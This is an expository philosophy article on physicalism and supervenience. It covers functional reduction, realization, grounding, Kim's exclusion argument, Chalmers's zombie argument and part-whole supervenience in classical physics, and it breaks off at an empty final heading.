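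One objection to Horgan is that his demand for an explanation confuses what exists with what people can understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that the physical facts are wholly responsible for experience in a way that humans cannot grasp. Physicalism would then be true although nobody could meet Horgan's requirement. This possibility is a reason not to make an available explanation part of the definition of physicalism, but it is not a reason to believe that the physical facts really are responsible. In 2003, Michael Lynch and Joshua Glasgow raised a different problem. They argued that whatever links the mental to the physical must itself be acceptable to a physicalist. If the link is a further non-physical fact, physicalism is false. If a second link makes the first acceptable, the same question arises about that second link.

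Kim's own answer was functional reduction, which he set out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). It begins by defining a property through its causal role. A gene, for example, is whatever transmits inherited characteristics from parents to offspring. Scientists then find what plays that role, which is DNA in organisms on Earth, and explain how it does so. After that, they don't need to explain why DNA is accompanied by genes, because having genes is just having something that plays that role.

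If we define pain as the state that tissue damage causes and that makes a creature wince and withdraw, the same method applies. Neuroscientists look for the state that plays this role in humans and explain how it does so. Anyone physically like Ann, under the same physical laws, is in a state that plays the same role, and is therefore in pain. This would explain the supervenience of pain in the way Horgan wanted. It would also allow an octopus to be in pain, since a different state could play the role there.

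Kim thought that the method would work for beliefs, desires and intentions, but not for the way experiences feel. The causal role of pain does not seem to define how pain feels. Two people might sort ripe tomatoes from lettuces equally well even if red looks to one the way green looks to the other. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he allowed that a functional account could cover the similarities and differences among a person's experiences, because these affect what the person can tell apart, but not the intrinsic quality of each experience. He concluded that physicalism is true of nearly everything, but not of felt qualities. Some physicalists reply that the causal role of pain does fix how it feels, even if this is not obvious from the concept of pain. Either way, the account explains the supervenience of experience only if what an experience is like consists in its causal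 role.

### Realization

Other physicalists make a similar idea part of the definition of physicalism. They hold that everything is either physical in the narrow sense or realized by something that is. On Melnyk's exact account of realization, a particular physical state p realizes a particular mental state m if four conditions hold. Applied to Ann's pain, the conditions are as follows.

1. What it is for there to be a pain is for there to be some state or other that plays a certain role, the pain role.
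2. Ann's brain state is of a kind that must play the pain role, given the laws of physics and the physical circumstances.
3. Those laws and circumstances obtain.
4. The pain whose existence follows from the first three conditions is Ann's pain.

The first three conditions together entail that there is a pain, and the fourth ensures that it is this particular pain. The role need not be purely causal, and could include having a certain history or biological function. Melnyk argues that this account meets Lynch and Glasgow's requirement because realization involves nothing beyond the four conditions. These conditions concern only physical laws, physical states and identities, and every physical description of the world already presupposes that things are identical to themselves.

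Realization has an advantage over a bare claim of covariation because it explains supervenience as well as entailing it. The first condition is difficult to apply to experience. According to Melnyk, we learn identities of this kind empirically and not by analysing concepts, so it is no objection that the word "pain" does not mean "whatever plays the pain role". A dualist will still ask what evidence supports the identity for felt pain, as opposed to the behaviour that goes with it. Stoljar describes a more general problem about the properties that make up the role. If they are physical, the account becomes close to an identity theory. If other physical states realize them, they must have roles of their own, which threatens a regress.

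Wilson and Sydney Shoemaker define realization differently, in terms of causal powers. One property realizes another if the powers of the realized property are a subset of the powers of the realizer. A brain state that realizes pain, for example, can do everything the pain can do, and more. McLaughlin and Bennett point out that if a property has no causal powers, as may be true of mathematical properties, then every property realizes it, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A felt quality with no effects would therefore count as realized by every physical property. Wilson and Shoemaker can require that a realized property have some powers, but this alone does not show that there is nothing more to the property than its powers. If there is more, Stoljar notes, one property could realize another in this sense and still be quite different in kind.

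### Grounding

Since about 2000, many philosophers have preferred to define physicalism as the view that everything is either physical or grounded in the physical. Grounding distinguishes cases that supervenience does not. The existence of Socrates grounds the existence of the set containing only him, but not the reverse, although the two exist in exactly the same possible worlds. Likewise, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes trivially on facts about Sara's T-shirt, but those facts do not ground it.

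One fact can also ground another without the second supervening on the first. Kovacs describes a green beer bottle, which is green in virtue of being a particular shade, say shade 14. In one possible world the bottle is shade 21, which is also green, and in another it is brown. The bottle is not shade 14 in either world, but it is green in only the first. So the fact that the bottle is green does not supervene on the fact that grounds it, although it does supervene on the range of shades that the bottle could have. Pain is similar if it is multiply realizable. Ann's brain state may ground her pain, but she could lack that state in two worlds and still be in pain in one of them because of a different state.

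Wilson objected in 2014 that saying the physical grounds the mental leaves open most of what philosophers of mind want to know, including whether mental states reduce to physical ones and whether they cause anything. Stoljar replies that this neutrality may be an advantage, since people who disagree on these questions can all be physicalists. But grounding may be too neutral. Gideon Rosen has suggested that a follower of Moore could say that natural facts ground facts about goodness. If so, grounding does not exclude one of the positions that led philosophers to give up on supervenience.

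Melnyk's objections are aimed at those who treat grounding as primitive, meaning that it cannot be analysed in other terms. Being taller consists in having a greater height, so only things with heights can stand in that relation. Melnyk argues that if grounding does not consist in anything, nothing in its nature limits what it could relate, and a brain state could ground something thoroughly non-physical. Stipulating that grounded things are nothing over and above their grounds does not help, because a primitive relation cannot guarantee this. Melnyk also applies the requirement of Lynch and Glasgow. If Ann's brain state grounds her pain, the fact that it does so must be either physical or grounded in the physical. Grounding does not appear in physics, and if something physical grounds the fact, that is a second instance of grounding, which needs a ground of its own, and so on.

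Some philosophers who appeal to grounding don't regard it as primitive. Shamik Dasgupta, for example, understands it as a kind of explanation that can rest on the essences of things. Essence might explain why Socrates grounds the set whose only member is Socrates, since having him as a member is part of what that set is. For a physical state to ground pain in the same way, it would have to be part of the nature of pain that a certain kind of physical state is enough for it. A functionalist can say why this might be so, but only by adding an account of pain to the grounding claim. Someone who doubts that account still faces the original question of why this brain state goes with this feeling.

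### The exclusion argument

Kim also argued that if mental states supervene on physical states but do not reduce to them, they cause nothing. Suppose Ann touches a hot pan, feels pain and pulls her hand away. Let M be the pain, P the brain state on which it supervenes, and E the movement of her hand. Kim's argument against non-reductive physicalism relies on five claims.

1. Supervenience: P is sufficient for M.
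2. Irreducibility: M is not identical to P or to any other physical state.
3. Causal closure: if a physical event has a cause at some time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
4. Exclusion: no event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, unless it is overdetermined, as when two gunmen fire at once and either shot alone would have killed the victim.
5. The movements that people make because of their mental states are not in general overdetermined in this way.

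The movement of Ann's hand is a physical event, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, and P is the obvious candidate. The movement is not overdetermined, so by exclusion nothing distinct from P also caused it. The pain is distinct from P, so the pain did not make Ann move her hand.

The argument also applies to mental effects. Suppose the pain makes Ann afraid of the pan. Her fear supervenes on a later brain state, and once she is in that state she is afraid, whatever happened beforehand. The pain could therefore produce the fear only by producing the later brain state, which is a physical event with a physical cause. Kim concluded that mental states either reduce to physical states or have no effects. Functional reduction preserves the effects of beliefs and desires, because having a belief is then just being in the brain state that plays the belief's causal role. Kim thought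 felt qualities could not be reduced in this way, so they would have no effects. How the burn feels would not affect whether Ann pulls her hand away, or even whether she says that it hurts.

Critics have attacked several of the premises. Tiehen's *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* argues that causal arguments for physicalism fit badly with the role of causation in physics, which casts doubt on closure. Trenton Merricks has used a version of the argument to deny that non-living composite objects exist, because whatever such an object does, its parts already do. People who are sure that baseballs break windows may take this as evidence that the exclusion premise is false.

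Post, in *Review of Jaegwon Kim, Supervenience and Mind*, objects to the background assumption that things belong to the same real kind only in so far as they have similar causal powers. Post argues that a human heart that cannot pump is still a heart because of its evolutionary history, in which earlier hearts pumped blood. Post thinks memory and belief are also kinds that depend on their history. But the objection does not show how a mental state that has effects can share them with its physical base, and it is not clear that history determines what counts as a feeling of pain.

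The subset account of realization offers a non-reductive physicalist a more direct reply. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, starts from the idea that higher-level things, such as minds, depend at any given time on physical things yet appear partly autonomous in what they are and what they cause. On the subset account, Ann's brain state has the power to make her withdraw her hand, along with other powers, such as affecting a brain scanner in a particular way. Her pain has the first power but lacks some of the others. The pain is therefore not identical to the brain state, and an octopus could have a state with the same powers as the pain but a different physical base. Yet when Ann withdraws her hand, only one power is at work, and it belongs to both the pain and the brain state. The gunmen are different because each has a separate power to kill. On this account, then, two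 distinct sufficient causes do not always compete, contrary to what exclusion requires.

Baysan notes that philosophers have usually argued for this inheritance of powers by citing its benefits, such as solving the exclusion problem, and looks for an argument that does not rely on them. Such an argument matters because a reductionist will reply that if the brain state already has the power, the pain contributes nothing of its own. The non-reductive physicalist can answer that the pain was never meant to contribute anything extra, and that doing so would violate closure. This answer is plausible for a state whose nature consists in its powers. But if there is more to the hurtfulness of pain than what pain does, the inherited powers explain why pain has effects without explaining why it hurts or whether its hurting helps produce them.

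## Whether experience supervenes on the physical

Physicalism is false if a minimal physical duplicate of our world could lack some of our experiences. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that such a duplicate is possible. He accepts that brain processes reliably give rise to experience, but holds that they do so only because of laws of nature that could have been different.

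### Water, life and experience

Chalmers distinguishes logical from natural supervenience. Natural supervenience holds given our laws of nature, as the link between electrical and thermal conductivity does. Logical supervenience is stricter and holds only if it is incoherent to suppose that the other facts change while the physical facts stay the same.

Facts about water supervene logically on the physical facts. To show this, *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers, 2002) considers someone who knows the complete physical truth about the world and reasons perfectly. This person could work out that a liquid composed of H2O falls as rain and fills the oceans, and conclude that there is water. It would make no sense to suppose that a physically identical world might contain no water. Life is similar. Biologists have to explain things such as growth, metabolism and reproduction, and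 anyone who knew how all the parts of an organism moved could tell that it grew and reproduced.

Scientists can hope to explain how the brain discriminates colours, makes information available for speech and controls behaviour, because each of these is a function, and explaining a function only requires finding a mechanism that performs it. Chalmers calls explaining such functions the easy problems of consciousness, and explaining why experience accompanies them the hard problem. He argues that physical accounts leave the hard problem unsolved because they explain only structure and function. Kim reached a similar conclusion about felt qualities because he found that he could not define them by their causal roles.

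Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker objected in 1999 that facts about water can't be deduced from microphysics either, because nobody can define "water" in microphysical terms. If they are right, our inability to deduce facts about experience from microphysics is no sign that experience is non-physical. Chalmers and Jackson replied in 2001 that a deduction does not require an explicit definition. For example, people can often judge from a description of a case whether someone knows something, although philosophers have never agreed on a definition of knowledge. How water looks and tastes does resist deduction, but that is a fact about the experience of those who see and drink it.

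Chalmers concludes that experience supervenes naturally but not logically on the physical, and that basic psychophysical laws connect the two. This is a form of property dualism. Gambini and Pullin (2024), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, object that, given causal closure, such laws leave experience without any effects, as in Kim's exclusion argument. They think this conflicts with people's ability to reflect on their own experience.

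### The zombie argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* defines a zombie as a being exactly like one of us in all physical respects but without conscious experience. Zombies behave as we do, and some spend a lot of time discussing consciousness. Hardly anyone thinks they exist, and the argument concerns only whether they could have existed. World 3, the physical copy of world 1 in which the copies of Ann and Bo feel nothing, is a small zombie world.

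In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers uses P for the complete microphysical truth about our world and Q for any truth about experience, such as the truth that Ann is in pain.

1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, then P without Q is metaphysically possible.
3. If P without Q is metaphysically possible, then physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

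The third premise is the least controversial, because it follows from the supervenience claim that physicalists accept. To allow for the harmless spirits Horgan imagined, Chalmers can add to P the statement that our world contains nothing beyond what P requires. The argument then concerns only minimal physical duplicates.

In the first premise, "conceivable" means ideally conceivable. A hypothesis is ideally conceivable if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone, however long and well they reasoned. Many people can suppose that a complicated mathematical theorem is false without noticing a contradiction, but a proof would rule that out, so it is not ideally conceivable. The hypothesis that there is a flying pig is almost certainly ideally conceivable. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the description of a zombie seems coherent and that nobody has found a hidden contradiction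 in it.

The second premise takes the argument from what people can conceive to what could have been the case. If it is true, experience does not supervene on the physical with metaphysical necessity. Experience could still supervene naturally, and Chalmers thinks that zombies probably cannot exist under our laws of nature.

### Inverted colours and Jackson's Mary

The argument also works with inverts instead of zombies. An invert is a physical duplicate of someone but has a different experience. Kim's two people who sort tomatoes from lettuces equally well would be an example if their brains also matched molecule for molecule. If Q is the truth that Ann is having exactly the experience she has, then a world where her duplicate is an invert is also a case of P without Q. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that a physical duplicate with a different experience is conceivable.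 Chalmers points out that the difference could be as small as a slightly different shade, for a moment, at one point in the background of what Ann sees.

If inverts are possible, then two people can be physically alike and differ in their experience, so strong supervenience fails and physicalism is false. But it would not follow that a physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack experience altogether, because the physical facts might guarantee that there is some experience without determining what it is like.

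Jackson's knowledge argument of 1982 reaches a similar conclusion. Mary is a neuroscientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she does, there is a fact about colour vision that is not a physical fact. Lewis replied that Mary gains only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. Other physicalists say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way, as someone who knows that Venus is in the sky may learn that the evening star is, although they are the same planet. By the late 1990s Jackson had also rejected the argument. He had originally held that felt qualities have no effects, which implies that Mary's surprise at seeing red is not caused by what seeing red is like. He came to think that what an experience is like consists in how it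 represents the world, and that this follows from the physical facts.

### Whether zombies are conceivable

Analytic functionalists reject the first premise because they think that calling Ann conscious means that she has states that play certain roles in her thinking and behaviour. Her physical duplicate has states that play the same roles, so the duplicate is conscious by definition. Chalmers replies that people's being conscious seems to be a further fact, beyond their having states that play these roles, and that denying this would require an exceptionally strong argument.

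Illusionists, such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, hold that the felt qualities that make trouble for physicalism do not exist. They say people think they have such qualities because the brain misrepresents its own states. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, describes Dennett's view as the claim that qualia are nothing more than the states that produce people's reports about them. Strictly, an illusionist need not find a contradiction in P without Q. If Q says that Ann has the disputed qualities, the illusionist can reply that Q is false and that our own world lacks such qualities. Chalmers nevertheless regards this as essentially the same position as analytic functionalism. Illusionists and analytic functionalists agree that people are conscious only in the sense of having certain functional capacities. They disagree only about whether to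 use the word "conscious" for having those capacities.

The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. Illusionists answer that the illusion is a false judgement, and that a judgement need not feel like anything. Love asks what first-person reports could be evidence of, if the conviction that there is something more to redness does not count as evidence. An illusionist can say they are evidence of how the brain represents itself. If scientists could explain in physical terms why everyone believes in felt qualities, the fact that people hold this belief would be weaker evidence that it is true. Chalmers accepts this about other people's beliefs, but holds that each person also has evidence from their own case. Illusionists deny that this evidence is as reliable as it seems, and Chalmers acknowledges that at this point the debate usually comes down to intuition.

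Dennett also compares Chalmers with the vitalists, who thought that physical processes could not account for life. A vitalist might have insisted that a hard problem of life would remain after biologists had explained all its functions, and would have been wrong. Chalmers replies that vitalists did not generally argue this way. They agreed that growth, reproduction and other functions were what needed explaining, and doubted only that physical mechanisms could perform them. The vitalist Broad, for example, thought that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, but did not think this about consciousness. The history of biology therefore contains no case in which explaining all the functions dissolved a further problem like that of experience.

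Zombies may seem conceivable now, but further reflection or new science may reveal a contradiction. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because any future physics will still describe structure and how it changes over time. Such a description could rule out zombies only if the concept of experience were itself a concept of structure or function, as analytic functionalists claim. Some critics add that ordinary people cannot know what an ideal reasoner could rule out. Chalmers answers that sometimes they can, since everyone knows, for instance, that no amount of reasoning could rule out a table in the next room.

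If a zombie duplicate of Ann says that her hand hurts, it is hard to say whether the claim is mistaken, insincere or meaningless. John Perry argues that people find zombies conceivable only if they already believe that experience has no effects, since the zombie behaves just as Ann does. Chalmers disagrees, because someone who believes, as Descartes did, that the mind moves the body can still conceive of the same movements occurring without their mental causes. Some physical events in such a world would have no sufficient cause, or would have new causes, but this is not a contradiction. Objections that depend on the complete absence of experience also do not apply to inverts, who have experiences that differ from ours.

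The word "zombie" may also influence people's judgements. In the experiments reported in *Zombie Intuitions*, people judged the same creature differently depending on whether the description called it a "zombie" or a "duplicate". This is a reason to distrust first impressions of the case, but Chalmers's premise is about what remains conceivable after ideal reflection, and the argument from inverts doesn't need the word.

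### From conceivable to possible

*The Conscious Mind* argues first that the physical facts do not necessitate the facts about consciousness a priori, in a way that reasoning alone could establish, and then that they do not necessitate them a posteriori, in a way that could be learned only with the help of empirical evidence. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, a reply to critics of the book, Chalmers calls those who resist the first part type-A materialists and those who resist the second type-B materialists. Type-A materialists hold that reasoning could close any gap between the physical facts and experience. Type-B materialists admit that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible.

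Type-B materialists often compare pain with water. Saul Kripke argued that water could not have been anything other than H2O, although people could discover this only by investigation. It is therefore conceivable but not possible that water is not H2O. In the same way, type-B materialists argue, it may be conceivable but not possible for a certain brain state to occur without pain, because pain is that brain state.

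Chalmers replies that conceivability is still linked to possibility in the case of water. Someone who conceives that water is not H2O imagines a world whose oceans contain a similar liquid made of something else, called XYZ. That world is possible, but it is not a world where water is XYZ, because we use "water" for the liquid in our own oceans, which is H2O. If we discovered that our own world was like that, however, we ought to conclude that water is not H2O. His revised principle is that for any ideally conceivable hypothesis, there is a possible world that would make the hypothesis true if it turned out to be our own.

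If this principle is correct, there is a possible world that would be a zombie world if it turned out to be ours. In the case of water, the imagined world contains no water, only something that resembles it. Kripke noticed that pain is different, because anything that feels like pain is pain. The zombie world therefore cannot contain real pain that fails to feel like pain.

Some type-B materialists, such as David Papineau, reply that identities do not need explaining. If pain is a certain brain state, they say, there is no further question about why the two go together. Chalmers objects that the identity of water and H2O can be deduced from the complete physical truth about the world, but the identity of pain and a brain state cannot be deduced from anything more basic. He adds that elsewhere in science, only fundamental laws are like this. He concludes that the proposed identity is really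 a basic law connecting two properties, which physicalists call an identity to preserve physicalism. A materialist can answer that a law needs two distinct properties to connect, and that whether pain and the brain state are distinct is the point in dispute.

Others, following Brian Loar, accept that experience is a special case but attribute this to the way people think about their own experiences. A person can think of pain by having it or imagining it, without describing it. The concept used in such thoughts has no logical connection to the concepts of neuroscience, even if both refer to the same state. People would therefore be able to conceive of the brain state without the pain even if the two were identical. Chalmers discusses this strategy in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*. Its proponents offer a physical explanation of why people find an explanatory gap, rather than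 explaining consciousness directly in physical terms.

His reply is a dilemma about the special concepts. If a physical duplicate of Ann could conceivably lack them, the physical facts do not explain why Ann has them. If any conceivable duplicate would have them, then zombies have them too, and since zombies do not know what pain is like, the concepts do not explain how Ann knows this. Some materialists accept that zombies would lack the concepts, because they hold that Ann's concept of pain contains an experience of pain. If that experience is a brain state, the concept is still physical. This answer is consistent, but it relies on the same unexplained identity between experience and brain state that the strategy was meant to make less puzzling.

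David Braddon-Mitchell, John Hawthorne and Stalnaker have proposed a different explanation, that "consciousness" may refer to a non-physical property if people have one and to a physical property if they do not. Reasoning alone cannot rule out dualism, so it cannot rule out that the word refers to something non-physical, in which case zombies would be possible. Zombies could therefore seem possible even if physicalism is true. Chalmers answers that this shows only that it is conceivable that zombies are possible, whereas the first premise is that no amount of reasoning could rule out that someone in the actual world is a zombie.

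The emergentist Wilson described, who holds that the laws of nature could not have been different, can also deny that zombies are possible. Chalmers replies that this does not help materialists, because pain is still distinct from its physical causes. He regards the position as property dualism with necessary laws.

### Structure and what has the structure

Chalmers accepts that the argument has a gap. The term "mass" seems to refer to whatever resists acceleration and attracts other masses in a certain way. Suppose some other property plays this role in another possible world. If that world turned out to be ours, we would say that it contained mass. But if "mass" refers to the particular property that plays the role in our world, as "water" refers to H2O, the other world contains no mass. The two worlds then share a structure of relations and laws, but different properties fill the roles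 in it.

This affects what the zombie argument proves. People who conceive of a zombie world may be conceiving of a world that duplicates only the structure of ours. If experience depends partly on the properties that have the structure, such a world could lack experience although a complete duplicate could not. Chalmers's revised conclusion is that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true. Russellian monism holds that physics describes the structure of matter but leaves out the intrinsic properties that have it, and that these properties are closely tied to consciousness. Panpsychists think these properties are experiences, and panprotopsychists think they are properties that can make up experiences.

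Daniel Stoljar reached a similar position by distinguishing two senses of "physical". In one sense, physical properties are those that physical theory describes. In the other, they include any further properties physical objects have in themselves. Zombies that match us only in the first kind of property might be conceivable, while zombies that match us in both might be inconceivable to someone who understood both kinds. Whether Russellian monism is a form of physicalism depends on which sense is used, and Chalmers says that many physicalists will want to reject it anyway. Russellian monism also faces similar arguments, since Philip Goff has used a version of the zombie argument against panpsychism.

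### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers surveyed philosophers on many of these questions in October and November 2020 and received 1,785 complete responses, from about 23 per cent of those invited. According to its *Survey Results*, 51.9 per cent of the 1,733 who answered the question about the mind accepted or leaned towards physicalism, and 32.1 per cent non-physicalism.

Of the 1,610 philosophers who answered the question about zombies, 36.5 per cent said that zombies are conceivable but not metaphysically possible, 24.4 per cent that they are metaphysically possible, and 16.4 per cent that they are inconceivable. The rest gave other answers. About three in five therefore accepted that zombies are conceivable, but most of these did not accept that they are possible. Inconceivability was the least popular of the three views, which fits Chalmers's description of type-A materialists as a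 distinct minority. More philosophers rejected physicalism than thought zombies possible. This is consistent because Russellian monists and those who think psychophysical laws are necessary can reject both physicalism and the possibility of zombies.

PhilPapers also asked smaller groups about consciousness. Of 998 respondents, 62.4 per cent said there is a hard problem and 29.8 per cent said there is not. Of 1,020 asked about theories of consciousness, 33.0 per cent favoured functionalism, 22.0 per cent dualism, 13.3 per cent the identity theory, 7.5 per cent panpsychism and 4.5 per cent eliminativism, the view that consciousness does not exist. Many philosophers therefore seem to think both that there is a hard problem and that physicalism is true.

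A later survey, *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), asked non-philosophers the same questions about consciousness and digestion, including whether a physical basis is necessary and sufficient for each. They generally treated digestion as physical, but their judgements about consciousness were mixed.

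## The claim that systems can differ only in their parts or relations

A brain consists of cells, which consist of molecules, and most physicalists expect the state of the whole to follow from the states of its parts and how they fit together. This is also a supervenience claim, but about wholes and their parts instead of minds and bodies. Part-whole supervenience is the claim that a whole cannot differ without a difference in its parts or in the relations among them.

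The two kinds of supervenience often appear together. Gambini and Pullin (2025) write in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* that the classical physicalist programme is to explain consciousness in terms of supervenience, then add that two classical systems are equal if their parts and the relations between them are equal. Gambini (2025) defines supervenience for any two sets of properties in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, then says that any difference between two classical systems must lie in their parts or in how the parts are related. These two claims about classical systems are equivalent, because if equal parts and relations guarantee equal systems, unequal systems must differ in their parts or relations.

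The word "classical" has two senses here. In "classical physicalist programme" it most naturally means customary, while in "classical system" it means described by physics before quantum mechanics, which physicists usually take to include relativity. A physicalist can hold that a brain's physical state fixes its experience and leave it to physics to discover what physical states are like, so following the customary programme does not require believing that the world is classical. From here on, "classical" has only the second sense.

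### Healey's exact version

Richard Healey gives an exact version of the claim, which he calls Physical Property Determination, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Holism and Nonseparability in Physics*. According to this claim, physical objects in a given domain that undergo only a certain type of process cannot differ in their qualitative intrinsic physical properties and relations unless their basic physical parts differ in theirs. Healey calls the denial of this claim Physical Property Holism.

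Without the word "intrinsic", the claim would be false. *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience* (Sider 2003) gives the example of two armies whose parts are alike, only one of which is surrounded. That difference lies outside the armies, so we should not expect the soldiers to differ. The word "qualitative" excludes properties that involve a particular individual. If only one of two exactly similar coins is in Ann's pocket, the coins differ in that property but not in what they are like.

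What counts as a basic part depends on the process. When hydrogen burns to form water, the same atoms are there before and after, so they can count as basic parts. They cannot when hydrogen fuses into helium, because the hydrogen atoms do not survive.

Healey takes "cannot" to express broadly physical necessity, so the claim fails if a true and complete theory of physics allows two situations in which the parts match but the wholes differ. The claim compares only systems that obey the same physical laws, so its necessity is weaker than the kind physicalists need for the mind, which has to hold whatever the laws are.

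Finally, the claim is about physical properties, so it applies to experience only if experience is itself a physical property or supervenes on physical properties.

### Which relations count

The claim becomes trivial if the base can include every relation among the parts. Healey describes a "complete composition relation", which holds among some parts exactly when they compose this very whole with all its properties. If that relation counts, two wholes that differ in any way must also differ in a relation among their parts. Merricks (1998), in *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, makes the same point with the relation of composing a square red object. The existence of a square red object trivially supervenes on some atoms' standing in that relation.

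The same trick would remove any problem about consciousness. Ann's neurons stand in the relation of composing someone in pain, and her zombie copy's neurons do not. If that relation counts, Ann and the zombie differ in the relations among their parts, so someone could accept both the zombie and part-whole supervenience for experience. Part-whole supervenience would then exclude nothing, and so would give no information about how wholes depend on their parts.

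Healey therefore admits only those properties and relations that the parts have in themselves, regardless of what follows for any whole they compose. He concedes that this is imprecise, since "intrinsic" has no generally accepted definition, but it excludes the complete composition relation. Merricks allows only the spatiotemporal and causal relations between atoms. In classical physics the list can be shorter. Karakostas (2008), in *Atomism versus Holism in Science and Philosophy*, argues that the intrinsic properties of the parts and the spatiotemporal relations among them are enough to determine the whole, including the forces within it.

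The opposite mistake is to leave all relations out of the supervenience base. Two 1 kg bodies can be a metre or a kilometre apart without either being any different in itself. The base must therefore include distances, unless a body's location counts as one of its properties, as Paul Teller once held.

### Energy in a classical system

Suppose two bodies of 1 kg are moving at 2 and 3 metres per second. A moving body has an energy of half its mass times the square of its speed, so together they have:

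½ × 1 × 2² + ½ × 1 × 3² = 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 joules

Now suppose that a spring of negligible mass joins them, with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. While the spring is at its natural length it stores no energy, and the total is still 6.5 joules. If it is stretched by 0.1 metres, it stores half its stiffness times the square of the stretch:

½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 joules

The total is then 7.0 joules. The spring and the bodies' masses and speeds are the same in both cases. Only the distance between the bodies differs, so the wholes differ in a relation between their parts. The total is more than the sum of the kinetic energies, but it is still a function of the parts' properties and the distance between them.

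This calculation also relies on laws. Hüttemann, in *Physicalism and the Part-Whole Relation*, points out that facts about isolated bodies are never enough to explain even the simplest compound. Physicists also need a law of composition, which here is that the energies add, and a law of interaction if the bodies affect each other. Two bodies that attract each other by gravity, for example, have an additional energy of −Gm₁m₂/r, where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is the gravitational constant. If G were twice as large, this energy would double for the same bodies at the same distance. The parts and their relations therefore fix the whole only under given laws, which is why Healey's "cannot" means physical impossibility.

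The same holds for any number of particles. Gambini and Pullin (2024), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem*, note that each particle needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, so any quantity belonging to a system of N particles can be calculated from 6N numbers. The two bodies on the spring have 12. Once the masses and the laws are known, these numbers determine the system's total momentum, centre of mass and energy. They also determine the relations between the particles, because the distance between two particles can be calculated from their positions.

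Healey applies this to a boiling kettle. Short-range attractive forces hold the water molecules in the liquid, and heating gives the molecules enough kinetic energy to escape. Boiling is a process of the whole kettleful, but it supervenes on the energy of each molecule at each point on its path and on the fields that produce the forces there. Two kettles could not match in all these respects while only one boiled.

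Large systems might still obey laws of their own. Broad thought that some compounds have behavior nobody could deduce from how their components behave separately or in other combinations. According to *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), neither classical nor quantum physics contains fundamental forces that appear only when the number of bodies exceeds some threshold, and forces between pairs of bodies are enough. If chemistry or biology did need a special force for certain configurations, the resulting phenomena would not supervene on the facts about pairs, but they could still supervene on the complete arrangement of the parts together with the special law. Part-whole supervenience is therefore compatible with Broad's view unless the laws, as well as the relations, are restricted.

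### Humean supervenience and separability

Lewis defended a much bolder doctrine that he called Humean supervenience, after David Hume's denial of necessary connections. On this view, the world is "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". The base is made up of qualities that something no larger than a point can have, together with the distances in space and time between points. Everything else supervenes on this arrangement.

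Humean supervenience is stronger than Healey's claim in two ways. Healey's basic parts can be of any size, whereas Lewis's base contains only points or things the size of points. Healey also holds the laws fixed, whereas for Lewis the laws supervene on the mosaic, so two worlds with the same arrangement of qualities must have the same laws. The doctrine covers minds, which are part of the "everything else" that supervenes. Lewis did not think it held in every possible world, and limited it to worlds without alien properties. Sider reports that Lewis would not have grieved if physics had refuted it, because his aim was to defend it against philosophical objections.

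Albert Einstein stated a related principle in 1935, that the real state of a pair of systems consists precisely of the real state of each, and that these two states have nothing to do with one another. Philosophers of physics call this separability. Karakostas, following Don Howard, states it as two conditions: every physical system has its own distinct state, and these states, together with the spatiotemporal relations between the systems, completely determine the state of any compound system. The first condition goes beyond part-whole supervenience, which requires only that wholes do not vary independently of their parts and the relations between those parts.

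Separability is different from locality, the principle that what happens to one thing has no immediate effect on something distant. In Newton's theory of gravity, moving the Sun would immediately change its pull on the Earth, so locality fails, but separability holds because each body still has its own position and momentum. In *Quantum Mechanics and Reality*, Einstein (1948) called the methods of quantum mechanics fundamentally unsatisfactory. He denied that a system's quantum state is its real state, partly because he was committed to separability. Entangled particles are the standard example of a pair whose quantum state does not follow from the states of its members.

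### Velocity at an instant

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classical physics contains no definite counterexample to part-whole supervenience, but velocity is a doubtful case. Half of the 6N numbers are velocities, and it is not obvious that velocity is an intrinsic property of a particle at a moment. Physicists define it as the limit of the particle's average velocities over shorter and shorter intervals around that moment, so a particle that existed only for an instant would have no velocity.

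The spring example shows why it matters that the base includes velocity. Suppose the bodies are moving as before and the spring is stretched by 0.1 metres, so the system has 7.0 joules of energy. In a second system, identical bodies are at rest the same distance apart, and the energy is 0.5 joules. If the base left out velocity, the two systems would match in their parts and relations at that instant but differ in their energy, so part-whole supervenience would fail even for this simple mechanical system.

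Butterfield (2005), in *Against Pointillisme about Mechanics*, argues that instantaneous velocity is extrinsic, but only barely. Having a velocity implies something about other times, but the particle's path during any interval around the moment, however short, is enough to fix it. David Albert and Frank Arntzenius held that velocity is not part of a particle's instantaneous state, because a state at one time should not restrict states at other times by definition alone. Sheldon Smith replied that it is, because a particle with a given velocity now could have any position and velocity at any other time, and physicists include velocity in the state anyway.

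Healey responds by widening the base from points to arbitrarily small neighbourhoods of points. In the spring example, the whole then supervenes on its parts again, because the moving and resting bodies differ during even the shortest interval. The difficulty therefore affects Lewis's doctrine, which assigns qualities to points, more than it affects part-whole supervenience. Butterfield adds that even the classical mechanics of continuous bodies has to refer to extended regions as well as points, but that this is unlike the holism quantum theory suggests.

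### Parts and wholes, minds and bodies

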